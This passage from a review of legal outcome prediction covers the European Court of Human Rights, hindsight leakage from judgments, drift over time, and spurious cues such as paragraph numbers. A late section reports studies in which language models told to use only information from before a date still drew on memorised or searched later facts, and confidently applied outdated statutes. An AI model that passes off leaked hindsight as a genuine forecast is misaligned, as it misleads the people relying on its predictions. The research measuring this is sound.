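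The forecasts from communicated cases lost much less, three to four points compared with 2019, so the cases themselves had not become much harder to predict. The link the models had learned between the wording of the judgments and their outcomes had weakened. This could happen if a model relied on a superficial cue in the judgments and that cue changed, though the researchers' checks found no such change. H-BERT's accuracy was 92% one year and 56% the next, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how well it would do on another year's judgments.

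The best forecasts in 2020, from the support vector machine, were 65% accurate, two points below always answering "violation". The program had been trained on equal numbers of both outcomes, but the test set had two violations for every non-violation. It did learn something, since it found 51% of the non-violations, all of which the simple rule misses, but it missed 28% of the violations. Its macro F1 was .61, against .40 for the rule.

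### Removing the giveaways

Most courts publish judgments but not the documents that the parties filed, so researchers have tried to keep signs of the outcome out of the text they take from judgments. Watson and colleagues tried this with 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their programs used a short description of each claim and a summary of its facts to predict whether the worker had won, lost or got some other result. A language model wrote the summaries under instructions designed to keep out the outcome, but legal experts still found language that pointed to the result in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, about a quarter.

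The researchers' best simple classifier counted runs of three words and scored a macro F1 of .62. They had the language model DeepSeek mark which of the classifier's 5,000 features might reveal the outcome. It marked 200, including "claimant failed to". A classifier that used only these 200 phrases scored .56, while doctoral students in employment law who had read the same summaries scored .51. When the researchers retrained the full classifier without the 200 phrases, its score fell by less than one point. They concluded that models use revealing phrases when these are present but do not depend on them, and that judgments are usable if researchers check them for such phrases.

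The list of 200 phrases is not reliable enough to settle the matter. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each judged a sample of 30 phrases, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53% of them. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like the name of a common type of unpaid wages claim. So the list probably contains harmless phrases and misses some revealing ones.

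Removing phrases also does not correct for the choice of which facts to include. In the prison example, no check for suspicious wording would catch "exercise yard", because the phrase reveals the verdict only through its connection with the judges' reasoning. The classifier that Watson and colleagues retrained may still benefit from this kind of hindsight, and we cannot measure how much from judgments alone.

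Medvedeva and McBride instead recommend that researchers always test a program on documents from before the decision, though training it on judgments is acceptable if that helps. They think the safest test is to record predictions for pending cases and wait for the court to rule.

### Complaints, briefs and lower-court rulings

The Court has already edited the texts of communicated cases. Medvedeva and colleagues summarise a study that used rawer documents. In that study, Karl Branting and colleagues used complaints about lawyers' misconduct sent to a bar association in the United States to try to predict whether the association would investigate or close each complaint. They tested six machine learning systems and measured them by weighted F1, which is like macro F1 but gives the more common outcome more weight.

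The best score from the text of the complaints was .52. Adding other information, such as the lawyer's history, raised it to .55, and adding the codes that the association's intake staff had given to the allegations raised it to .70. Most of the gain thus came from a trained person's reading of the complaint. These were disciplinary proceedings, not court cases, but Medvedeva and colleagues expect something similar in Strasbourg, where forecasts from other early documents would probably be even less accurate than those from the Court's uniform summaries.

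Few researchers have used early documents at all. The 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride surveyed appeared between 2014 and August 2023. Of the twelve with data suited to forecasting, seven used text. In three more, the data were private, and the reviewers could not tell whether all of it came from before the judgment. At least 27 of the 171 papers were about the European Court of Human Rights. These are the main results that the survey gives for text from before the decision:

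| Text that the program read | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Communicated cases in Strasbourg | 75% accuracy, then 65–68% in the 2021 study |
| Plaintiffs' claims | 67% accuracy |
| Complaints | 61% accuracy |
| Lawyers' briefs | correlation of 0.48 |
| Lower-court rulings, German tax appeals | F1 of 0.57 |
| Lower-court rulings, Brazilian federal appeals | correlation of 0.37 |

The correlation in the table is the Matthews coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The 75% for Strasbourg is the only text-based accuracy above 70% in the survey. It may be too high, because Medvedeva and colleagues themselves put the accuracy of their earlier system, JURI, at around 70%.

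Accuracy in the twelve papers ranged from 56% to 79%. The 79% happens to match the headline result of 2016, but it comes from a study of U.S. asylum decisions that used data on weather and news trends. Papers that used text from published decisions have reported 98% for the European Court of Human Rights and 99% for French courts. Comparing individual figures across courts means little without base rates, but the difference between the two groups of papers is consistent with the 2021 experiment, which held the court and cases constant.

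High scores can also mislead people who use the systems. Medvedeva and McBride describe a website, ADELE, where anyone can enter a claim about value added tax in Italy or Bulgaria and receive a prediction. Its developers had not trained or tested it on claims written by users. Some researchers have continued to build models from judgments since the survey. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) describes a model of the Grand Chamber's Article 6 decisions that uses the facts as the Court recorded them after ruling. The paper uses the model to examine which ruling should count as correct when a Chamber and the Grand Chamber may disagree.

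### Whether language models narrow the gap

The largest test using documents from before the decision is *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, which covers 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in twelve U.S. states. A language model answered a fixed set of questions about each document, such as what relief the plaintiff wanted, and wrote a short summary. Another program turned the texts into lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. It then found the earlier cases most like the one in question and recorded how often the plaintiffs had won them. This comparison was the strongest predictor. The forecasts also used the records of the judges and law firms involved.

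The system predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, and 61% of its forecasts were correct. Losses, the most common outcome, made up 44% of cases. When the system gave a win or a loss more than a 90% probability, it was right 95 to 97% of the time. Tort cases, which concern injuries and other civil wrongs, were the most predictable, and disputes about business, property and intellectual property were among the least. After the researchers adjusted for case length, the forecasts did not become more certain as more documents arrived.

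The 61% may be slightly too high for a newly filed lawsuit. The study found that longer cases are harder to predict, and its test cases averaged seven documents, compared with more than eight in the training cases. The test cases were probably shorter because the researchers used the most recently filed cases and could include only those that had already ended. The system also made a forecast at every filing, so the figure includes forecasts from late in a case, when the judge may already have ruled on important motions. The study did not compare its forecasts with predictions made from the judges' final accounts of the facts.

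Liu and colleagues made that comparison with 657 civil cases from Chinese courts. Language models predicted whether the court had granted each of the plaintiff's claims fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, were right about 51% of the time when given the claims and the evidence that the parties had submitted, and about 56% of the time when given the facts as the judge had found them. Always answering "fully" would have been right for 39% of the claims. When the models predicted the judge's findings from the evidence before predicting the result, accuracy rose by one percentage point for GPT-4o and two for Claude, but fell for two smaller models specialised in law.

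The gap of about five points is much smaller than H-BERT's 27-point gap in Strasbourg, but it probably understates the real gap. The parties' own files were not available, so Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the lists of evidence from the published judgments. Each list is therefore the court's description of the evidence, written when the judge already knew the result.

The gap also looks small because the models gained little from the judge's findings. A classifier trained on many judgments with known results can learn which of a court's phrases go with which outcome, while a language model given only instructions has no such examples. In the study by Watson and colleagues, DeepSeek scored .47 without examples and .54 with five, while the classifier that counted three-word phrases scored .62.

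A recent experiment on the European Court supports the same conclusion. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law from judgments about freedom of expression. They also included the list of precedents that the Court had cited in its reasoning, a list that no applicant could have had before the ruling. They tried three sets of instructions: a brief one, one with an expert's step-by-step method, and one that had the model work out a method from the Court's own guide to Article 10.

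With the brief instructions, GPT-5.4 predicted 18 of 22 cases correctly, and with each of the other sets of instructions it predicted 17. Always answering "violation" would also have been right in 17. The margin of error on 22 cases is about 17 percentage points either way, so the model may be somewhat better or worse than this rule. Its score may also be inflated because its training data, which run to the end of August 2025, may include some of the cases, which the Court published from April 2025 onwards. In early experiments, the researchers found that models had memorised well-known cases.

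Stiglitz's model of the U.S. Supreme Court provides better evidence that language models can help predict decisions from documents written beforehand. It beat the rule "always reverse" in the 2024 term. Stiglitz had trained it on past cases with known votes, whereas Liu, Raina and their colleagues used models without such training. Researchers could try something similar for the Strasbourg court, because Medvedeva and colleagues have published communicated cases linked to their outcomes. They would have to test the model on cases decided after its training data ended.

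## Later years, other judges and other countries

Training a program on communicated cases keeps the Court's hindsight out of the text, but the program still learns from cases that judges have already decided. A forecaster applies it to cases that other judges will decide later, sometimes involving other states and other kinds of complaint. Its measured accuracy will hold for the new cases only if they resemble the old ones in the features the program uses.

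### Two kinds of change

Write x for the text of a case and y for its outcome. The probability that a case has a certain text and a certain outcome is a product of two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often texts of that kind reach the Court, and P(y | x) is how often the Court reaches outcome y in cases with such a text. A trained classifier is a fixed rule that gives one answer, ŷ(x), for each text. Its accuracy is a sum over all kinds of text:

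accuracy = Σ P(x) × P(y = ŷ(x) | x)

Either factor can change while the rule stays the same.

P(x) changes when new kinds of complaint arrive. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) point out in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* that correspondence, which Article 8 protects, looked very different forty years ago. Suppose that 80% of the correspondence cases in a training set concern prison staff who opened letters and 20% concern employers who read emails, and that the classifier is right in 90% of the letter cases and 60% of the email cases. Its accuracy is then 84%. If the proportions later reverse, its accuracy drops to 66%, even though the Court treats each kind of case as before.

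P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the case, changes when the Court starts deciding similar cases differently. In 1998, in *Sheffield and Horsham v. UK*, it held that the UK had not breached Article 8 by refusing legal recognition to two women who had undergone gender reassignment surgery. In 2002, in *Christine Goodwin v. UK*, it found a breach on very similar facts. A classifier trained on cases up to 2001 would have wrongly predicted no breach in *Goodwin* because the case resembled the earlier ones.

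A researcher can detect a change in P(x) before the Court decides any of the new cases by comparing their texts with the old ones. She can partly correct for it by giving more weight in training to the old cases that most resemble the new ones, if any do. She cannot detect a change in P(y | x) from the texts alone, so she has to wait for new decisions and retrain the classifier on them.

### Training on the past and testing on later years

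Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling belong to the group that could not reproduce the 2016 figures. They downloaded the Court's English judgments in September 2017 and trained a linear support vector machine for each of nine articles, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. They used the Procedure and Facts sections. In a separate experiment, they replaced the text with the surnames of the judges who had heard the case. These are the shares of cases that the classifiers got right in tenfold cross-validation:

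| Article | Cases | Text | Judges' surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (life) | 114 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) | 568 | 80% | 67% |
| 5 (liberty) | 300 | 71% | 67% |
| 6 (fair trial) | 916 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 (private and family life) | 458 | 72% | 59% |
| 10 (expression) | 212 | 61% | 56% |
| 11 (assembly) | 64 | 83% | 67% |
| 13 (effective remedy) | 212 | 83% | 73% |
| 14 (discrimination) | 288 | 75% | 66% |
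| Average | | 75% | 65% |

The researchers suggest that Articles 8 and 10 score low because each covers many different situations. The high score for Article 11 is doubtful. For every article, a program tried 4,320 combinations of settings on each of five parts of the judgment and kept the best one. With only 64 cases for Article 11, one of those 21,600 attempts can easily do well by chance. In cross-validation, the Article 11 classifier recognised 88% of the violations, but it recognised only 66% of 89 other violations that the researchers had set aside when they balanced the data. For most other articles, the classifier did about as well on the set-aside violations as in cross-validation, or better.

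These scores come from random splits. The researchers then trained new classifiers on cases up to 2013 and tested them on two later periods. They used only Articles 3, 6 and 8, which had the most cases, and again balanced the outcomes. They also trained classifiers only on cases up to 2005, ten years before the test period.

| Training and test cases | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
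|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, all cases | 80% | 80% | 72% | 77% |
| Random split, smaller sample | 78% | 78% | 72% | 76% |
| Trained to 2013, tested on 2014–2015 | 72% | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| Trained to 2013, tested on 2016–2017 | 70% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Trained to 2005, tested on 2016–2017 | 69% | 59% | 46% | 58% |

The second row controls for the amount of data, because a chronological split leaves fewer cases for training, which alone could lower the scores. The researchers drew a random sample of the same size as the pre-2014 training set (356 cases for Article 3, 746 for Article 6 and 350 for Article 8) and cross-validated on it. Accuracy fell by only one point, so the smaller training set does not explain the further loss of eight to ten points.

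The researchers had no such control for the ten-year gap. Its training sets contained only 112, 354 and 144 cases, which they acknowledge probably contributed to the low scores. The test sets are also small. The 46% for Article 8 means about 26 correct answers out of 56, against 36 for the classifier trained up to 2013, and either figure could be off by 13 points. Weighting every case equally, instead of every article, raises the average for the ten-year gap from 58% to 61%. The Article 3 classifier lost only one point with less than a third of the training data. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that accuracy was lower on later years, but weak evidence of how fast it declines as the gap grows. All these classifiers also used the text of judgments, so forecasts from text written before the decision would probably be less accurate still.

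Steging and colleagues found a smaller effect when they studied Article 6 in more detail. For each year from 1979 to 2022, they trained four kinds of model on all earlier cases and tested them on that year's. They compared the results with those of models trained on an equal number of cases drawn at random from earlier and later years. The models trained on random cases usually scored better, except for naive Bayes, a simple model, but the difference was much smaller for test years since 2000. Yet the classifiers of Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling lost the most on Article 6, 14 points compared with the control.

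A difference between the two designs may explain this. Steging and colleagues drew their random cases from before or after the test year, whereas ordinary cross-validation also trains on cases from the same year as the test cases. If the Court decides a group of nearly identical complaints in one year, a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, and the classifier can predict the outcome by matching them. A chronological split removes most of these matches. Some of the fall from 76% to 68% may therefore come from an inflated starting score, and only the rest from changes in the Court's caseload or its decisions. Neither team tested this explanation.

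Steging and colleagues also varied how far back the training cases went, from five years to 35, and tested on cases from 2013 to 2022. The length of the training period made almost no difference. They took this as a sign that the interpretation of Article 6 had stayed stable enough for machine learning, though they advise checking for landmark rulings. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling concluded from their own results that a system must keep adding new judgments to its training data. JURI SAYS and the Supreme Court model both do this, but the Supreme Court model's lead over simple rules still shrank under Chief Justice Roberts.

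### What the judges' surnames stand for

Predictions based only on judges' surnames were 65% accurate on average, compared with 75% for predictions based on the text and 50% for chance. Each case was represented by 185 entries, one per judge, recording only whether that judge had sat. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling concluded that the judges in the Chamber influence the decision to a large extent.

The surnames also indicate which state is accused, because the judge elected for that state always sits in the Chamber. A Polish judge's name, for example, often means that the case is against Poland. The names also give a rough date, because judges serve for limited periods, and some names tend to occur together because the Court's judges are divided into Sections. A classifier could reach 65% accuracy by working out the state and the period from the names, even if every judge would have voted the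 same way. To separate the judges' influence from these other factors, researchers would need to compare similar cases against the same state, from the same years, that different judges had decided.

The data also include only the result of each case, not the judges' votes. Lech Garlicki, a Polish judge, sat in 44 Article 13 cases in the training data, and 38 of them ended without a violation. His name therefore counts towards "no violation" of Article 13, whichever way he voted. For Article 14, the researchers report that his name points towards a violation, although his cases were almost evenly divided, with 34 violations and 36 non-violations. This can happen because the weight of one name depends on the names that appear with it.

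Judges' surnames stop being useful for prediction when the bench changes. Judges now serve a single nine-year term, so a judge who joined in 2005 under that rule would have left before the test period of 2016 and 2017. A classifier trained on surnames up to 2005 would have no weights for most of the names in that period. The researchers did not test this, because they used random splits for the surnames. An applicant also may not know which judges will sit when she decides whether to apply.

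*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* avoids most of this problem. It describes each judge and law firm by experience and past win rates in similar cases, counting only cases that ended before the new one began. A program can use such a record for a judge who was not in its training data, once that judge has decided some cases. The Supreme Court model treats justices in a similar way. In the civil cases, more information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts in disputes that were already predictable, but helped little in the unpredictable ones.

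### Countries as evidence

The text classifiers also relied on place names. For Article 2, the right to life, "Chechen Republic" was among the phrases that counted most towards a finding of violation, and "Bosnia and Herzegovina" counted towards a finding of no violation. Fragments such as "in case no" and "the court of", which have no obvious connection with the right to life, appeared near them in the list.

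The phrase "Chechen Republic" probably stands for a particular kind of case. The researchers quote one from 2017, *Abubakarova and Midalishova v. Russia*, in which two women alleged that Russian servicemen had killed their husbands in Chechnya and that the authorities had not properly investigated. The Court decided many complaints of this kind and often found a violation. If a family in Chechnya complained about a death in a hospital, the phrase would push the prediction in the same direction, even though the facts were unrelated. The phrase will also become rarer, because Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022 and the Court can examine only complaints against it about events before then.

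A forecaster can defend such cues against the charge of bias, because a state's record is evidence about what will happen in the next case against it. If the Court has found a violation in 95% of its judgments against one state and 60% of those against another, and two files look alike, the applicant suing the first state has the better chance. There are also legal reasons for this, since a state with overcrowded prisons or slow courts is likely to have the same problem next year. Judges may not hold a state's name against it, but a forecaster is only estimating what judges will do.

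The reply holds as long as the state's record is current. If the state builds new prisons, its old record becomes misleading, and a weight fixed during training will not reflect the change. A forecaster can instead recompute the record from recent judgments. But even a current record gives the same advantage to everyone who complains against that state. Someone who wants to know whether her own complaint is strong needs a program whose predictions depend on the facts of her case.

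*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) tested how much names contribute to predictions, using about 11,500 European Court cases. The researchers trained their models on cases up to 2013 and tested them on cases from 2014 to 2018, predicting whether the Court had found any violation. In a case of police violence, one neural network gave high weight to sensible words such as "concussion" and "bruises", but also to "Kharkiv" and the name of the local police station. The researchers then used a name-recognition program to replace every name with a label for its type, so "Kharkiv" became "LOCATION", and retrained all the models.

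| Model | Macro F1 with names | Macro F1 without names |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | .718 | .709 |
| Network reading the case as one sequence | .795 | .789 |
| Network reading fact by fact | .805 | .802 |
| HIER-BERT | .820 | .801 |

HIER-BERT, the same kind of network as the H-BERT in the 2021 experiment, lost the most without the names, about two points. Its score varied by about one point between training runs, so the loss is probably real but small. The researchers saw it as a sign of possible bias and suggested that this network adapts more freely to the vocabulary of its training documents. The other models scored almost the same without the names. This doesn't prove that the country had no effect on their predictions, because other words can reveal it. "Gendarmerie", for example, one of the words in the 2016 topics, points to only a few states, though it is not a name.

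### Cues from the way the Court files its documents

The scores of Chalkidis and colleagues come from later years, yet the best is .82, which seems to contradict the losses that Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling found. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason based on the data. Half of the roughly 7,000 training cases were labelled as non-violations, and 2,600 of these, almost three quarters, were applications that the Court had declared inadmissible.

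The Court's judgments give the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer in the Procedure section, which the dataset leaves out. Its inadmissibility decisions give them in a standard sentence at the start of the facts, so almost all the inadmissible cases began with a sentence containing the word "represented". The facts also start at a higher paragraph number in a judgment than in a decision, because the Procedure section comes first and uses the lowest numbers. A network can learn to recognise inadmissible cases from these signs without learning anything about human rights.

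Santosh and colleagues checked whether the network depended on paragraph numbers. Its macro F1 was .81 with the numbers in place. When they removed the numbers from the test cases only, it fell to .51, about what random guessing would score. Some of that fall may have come from the unfamiliar format. When they also removed the numbers before training, the network scored .83, so other parts of the text contained enough information to predict the label. The network had relied on the numbers because they were easier to use. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a case with a violation could also reverse a prediction.

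This fits the 2021 experiment, in which LEGAL-BERT scored high from opening pages alone and inadmissible applications also counted as non-violations. Such cues still work in a chronological test, because the Court used the same layout before and after 2013. Testing on later years reveals a program's reliance on a cue only if the cue has changed by then. A lawyer's draft application would not be laid out like either kind of document, so the program would fail on it.

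Classifiers depend on such cues more in some datasets than in others. When Watson and colleagues removed their 200 suspicious phrases from the test claims only, their employment tribunal classifier's score fell slightly, from .623 to .609.

To reduce the network's reliance on misleading cues, Santosh and colleagues first trained small decision trees to predict the outcome from single words and short phrases. They repeatedly collected the words the trees used, removed them and trained new trees. An expert on the Court then marked which of the collected words had no legal relevance, which takes much less time than annotating whole cases.

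Next they trained the network again with opponents. These are additional classifiers that try to guess, from the network's internal summary of a case, which state is accused, how long the text is and which of the marked words it contains. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on the outcome − λ × (error of the opponents)

Training rewards the network for its opponents' errors, so it learns to produce summaries that help predict the outcome but not the state, the length or the marked words. The setting λ controls how much weight those errors get.

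For predicting any violation, macro F1 fell only from .827 without paragraph numbers to .815 after the full treatment. Making the network unable to recognise the state had about the same effect on its own. Together with the results of Chalkidis and colleagues, this suggests that a country's record is evidence but adds only a point or two once a program has the facts.

### Comparison with the passages experts rely on

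Santosh and colleagues also compared the paragraphs that most influenced the network's predictions with those a legal expert considered relevant. For each case, they estimated how much each word had contributed to the prediction and combined the results by paragraph. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs, they counted how many of them were among the network's top ten.

In the test cases for predicting any violation, 28% of randomly chosen paragraphs matched the expert's. The ordinary network reached 30%, no better than chance given a margin of error of several points, although its predictions scored .81. After the researchers removed the paragraph numbers and applied the full treatment, the match rose to 34%. On another task, predicting which articles the Court had found violated, the match rose from 40% to 46%, with chance at 37%. The treated network matched the expert better than the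 ordinary one on every task, but its match was always below 50%.

One expert's choices are an imperfect standard. Santosh and colleagues used small samples, 25 cases for the first comparison and 50 for the second, and note that nobody had measured how far experts on the Court agree with each other. In the study by Watson and colleagues, a law professor and a doctoral candidate judged whether each of a set of phrases gave away the result, and they agreed on 73% of them.

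Even when a program's forecasts are right, it matters which paragraphs it uses, because that affects what happens when new cases differ from the training data. A program that relies on the hours a prisoner spent in his cell will stop working when the Court changes its view of prison conditions, but lawyers would notice that change and could correct for it. Users would have no warning if the program relied on paragraph numbers and stopped working because the registry changed its template.

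### When the model has already read the result

Forecasts from language models carry a further risk, which also arose with the Supreme Court, that the training text may include the ruling, press reports about it or later rulings that cite it. A model trained to predict the next word can memorize the link between a case and its outcome, then produce that outcome when given only the facts. Watson and colleagues warn that this risk is especially serious for court decisions, because so many are public and attract comment long after the ruling. Splitting the researchers' own data by date does not prevent this, because the model's developer chose its training text.

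Testing a model only on cases decided after its training data end prevents it from recalling the outcomes, but leaves few cases. Raina and colleagues estimate that roughly half of even their recent judgments could have been in GPT-5.4's training data. They expected little recall, because the press and scholars had discussed these cases less. They also note that older cases are safe to use only with older models, which are weaker.

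Another approach is to disguise the case. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) describes how a language model can rewrite a passage from a U.S. judgment, replacing every case name and citation with a plausible invented one and leaving the legal reasoning unchanged. A model that has only memorised the case should then do worse.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) applied this test to several models, using 406 passages from U.S. opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case but omits the statement of what that case decided, and the model has to pick the right statement. Replacing the names and citations with invented ones lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points (2 to 23 passages), depending on the model. Removing only the citation of the case in question lowered it by 0.5 to 5.2 points. When the models were given only that citation, their answers showed that they had absorbed much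 of the case law. The paper concludes that they have this knowledge but do not depend on it.

That is encouraging for matching a legal statement to a passage, where the surrounding text often contains strong hints. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the facts of a dispute often leave the outcome open, so a model gains more from having memorized the result. Unusual facts can also identify a famous case even after all names are removed.

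Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured recall from the reasons that a model gives. Their method breaks an explanation into single claims and finds the date when each became public. It then estimates how much each claim moved the prediction, by running the model with different subsets of the claims and averaging the change that each one makes. The leakage rate is the share of this total influence that comes from claims dated after the forecast was supposed to take place:

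leakage rate = influence of the later claims / influence of all claims

Suppose a model must predict the outcome of a 2018 appeal using only information available in 2017. It gives three reasons, with influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on its prediction, and one of the two weaker reasons refers to a 2019 ruling. The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that comes from later information, which here is 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

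Zhang and colleagues asked three models 2,769 yes-or-no questions about world events and told them to use only information from before a given date. For questions whose answers were public before the models' training data ended, the leakage rates were 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. For questions whose answers came later, which no model could have stored, the rates were 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The difference shows that the instruction did not stop the models from using what they had stored.

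Letting the models search the web increased leakage, even when the search tool returned only pages dated before the cutoff. The rates rose to 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%. On the questions with later answers, they were between 16.7% and 18.5%, and the searches must have been the source of that leakage. The date limit can fail because websites give unreliable dates and editors update old pages. A legal forecaster who tests a system on past cases with web search on could easily give it the ruling this way.

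These percentages are for general questions, and they cover only recall that appears in the explanation. If a model recalled a verdict but supported it only with arguments available at the time, the method would detect no leakage. Zhang and colleagues also tested stock returns, basketball salaries and court cases. They chose court cases as the task least likely to depend on later information, since judges rely mainly on precedent, statutes and the history of the proceedings. This assumption is reasonable for a routine appeal but less so for a famous one.

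### Models that apply the wrong version of the law

What a language model learned in training can also hurt its predictions when P(y | x) changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions about statutes amended after the models' training ended. Without access to outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 gave the right result about 40% of the time, and none of its legal reasoning was correct. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, such as lawful or unlawful, and guessing would have been right on about half of those. The models rarely refused to answer and in most cases confidently applied the old provision.

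The reverse error occurs when a court has to apply an earlier version of a statute, for example because the events took place before it was amended. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on cases under old and new versions of laws. All nine model configurations in its main test were more than 70% accurate on new-law cases and less than 25% accurate on old-law cases. Newer models had the same weakness, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol got 41% of the old-law cases right at its lowest reasoning setting and 33% at its highest.

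## Using a forecast to advise a client

Whether an accurate forecast would help a client depends on what she wants from a lawyer. Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the answer most favourable to forecasting in *The Path of the Law*, where he argued that people pay lawyers because courts command the power of the state, and they want to know when they risk coming up against it. He asked his audience to see the law as a "bad man" would, one who cares nothing for morality but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. To this man, a legal duty is only a prediction that he will suffer in some way if he does certain things. Holmes defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", and he expected the future of legal study to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics".

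The theory fits the client's position better than the judge's. A judge learns nothing from a prediction of her own decision, but the parties' lawyers want that prediction. Even for them, the theory is useful in practice only if someone can make such predictions. Jerome Frank, an American lawyer who later became a judge, argued in 1931 that the outcomes of lawsuits are almost impossible to predict (Lucy 2023, *Algorithms and adjudication*).

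Daniel Martin Katz, who later helped build the Supreme Court model, argues in *Quantitative Legal Prediction* (2013) that records of many similar cases could improve some of the predictions lawyers already make for clients. Clients ask whether they have a case, how much they stand to lose, what the case will cost, and what will happen if they leave a provision out of a contract. Alarie (2018), in *Turning Standards into Rules Part 1*, writes that lawyers' own predictions can go wrong because lawyers rely on rules of thumb and on the cases they happen to have handled, and because their clients' interests bias their judgment.

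### A predictor for tax disputes

Benjamin Alarie, Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon, law professors at the University of Toronto, built a tool of the kind Katz had in mind and founded a company, Blue J Legal, to sell it. Their main example, in the 2016 paper *Regulation by Machine*, was whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor for tax purposes. Canadian courts decide this with the *Wiebe Door* test, which weighs factors such as who controls the work, who owns the tools and who bears the risk of loss.

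According to a York University report on one of Alarie's talks, the researchers collected hundreds of Tax Court of Canada decisions on whether a worker was an employee or a contractor. They trained their program on most of the decisions, so that it learned how much weight judges had given each factor, and tested it on the rest. For each test case, the program predicted "employee" or "contractor" from the facts and gave its confidence as a percentage. It agreed with the court in over 90% of cases, and its confidence was low when it was wrong. According to another account of the talk, Slaw's *Machines Regulating Humans* (2017), lawyers enter the facts by answering a questionnaire based on the legal test, and the program shows them its prediction along with similar cases.

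Other studies report similar accuracy on the same question. *The use of AI in legal systems* (2023) reports more than 90% accuracy on cases kept out of training, from a collection of 538 Canadian and 217 U.S. decisions. *Neural Network Analysis of the Employee Classification Problem for Tax Purposes* describes an older neural network trained on rulings the U.S. tax authority issued between 1988 and 1993. It classified 91 to 97% of workers correctly, depending on the test.

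These scores are far above the 56 to 79% that Medvedeva and McBride found in studies with data suited to forecasting, probably because a judge had already settled the facts in the test cases. The Toronto program didn't have to work out who had really controlled the work, because that finding was already in the decision. Its 90% therefore measures outcome-based categorisation. Neither account of the talk gives the share of workers whom the court found to be employees, so it is also unclear how much better the program did than always guessing the more common answer.

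When clients wanted to use the tool for employment law, the founders warned that they had trained it only on tax cases (University of Toronto, 2017). They launched a separate tool for employment law that November.

### Facts still in dispute

Suppose a courier says that a delivery firm set her hours, and the firm says that she chose them. The program gives her an 85% chance of counting as an employee if the firm set the hours and 25% if it did not. Her lawyer thinks there is a 60% chance that the judge will believe her. Her chance of winning is then:

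P(win) = 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.61

A lawyer who enters the client's version into the questionnaire gets 85%, which is the client's chance of winning if the judge believes the courier. If the judge is only 40% likely to believe the courier, her chance falls to 49%, although the program's two figures are the same as before. The most important number here is the chance that the judge believes the courier, and it comes from the lawyer, who has met the witnesses and seen the documents. According to Lahav's *Understanding Litigation Risk*, lawyers base such estimates on their own and their colleagues' past cases, how judges in a particular court treat certain motions, and what local jurors are like.

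Medvedeva and McBride note that lawyers rarely tell a client that she will win or lose, or give her a percentage chance of winning. Lawyers instead warn that the law might change, that the court might not accept the client's account, or that new issues might come up during the proceedings. Each caveat concerns something already settled in the finished cases a program is trained on. A forecast can still be useful, but the lawyer has to add these caveats to it.

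### Arguments that appear in winning cases

A client may also ask whether her lawyer should argue the case differently. To answer, the lawyer needs to know P(win | do(x)), the share of wins there would be if someone gave every case feature x, whether or not it would otherwise have had it. A program that learns from past cases instead estimates P(win | x), the share of wins among past cases that have feature x.

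The earlier deposit tribunal example has 1,000 past claims by tenants. Some lawyers argue that the landlord acted in bad faith, mostly when the tenant has dated photographs of the flat. In this example, the photographs help tenants win and the argument makes no difference.

| Claims | Bad faith argued | Bad faith not argued |
|---|---|---|
| With photographs | 240 won of 300 (80%) | 80 won of 100 (80%) |
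| Without photographs | 30 won of 100 (30%) | 150 won of 500 (30%) |
| All claims | 270 won of 400 (67.5%) | 230 won of 600 (38%) |

The bottom row makes the argument look very effective, with a win rate 29 points higher. If z stands for whether the tenant has photographs, the two quantities are:

P(win | x) = Σ P(win | x, z) × P(z | x) = 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 67.5%

P(win | do(x)) = Σ P(win | x, z) × P(z) = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 50%

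The first formula weights the win rates by how common photographs are among claims that used the argument, and the second by how common they are among all claims. The second formula also gives 50% if no lawyer uses the argument. A tenant without photographs has a 30% chance whether or not her lawyer uses the argument, but the forecast of a program given data only on the argument would suggest that using it raises her chance to 67.5%.

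A program can also count a useful argument against the client. Suppose lawyers use an argument only in weak cases, as a last resort, and it raises the chance of winning from 30% to 40%. If the tribunal's average win rate is 50%, cases with the argument win less often than average, so the program would lower its forecast for a client who uses it.

The correction works only if z covers everything that affects both the choice of argument and the result. Here photographs were enough, but in real cases lawyers choose their arguments partly because of things that judgments don't record, such as how a witness came across in the first interview. Adding more cases with the same gap in their records would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

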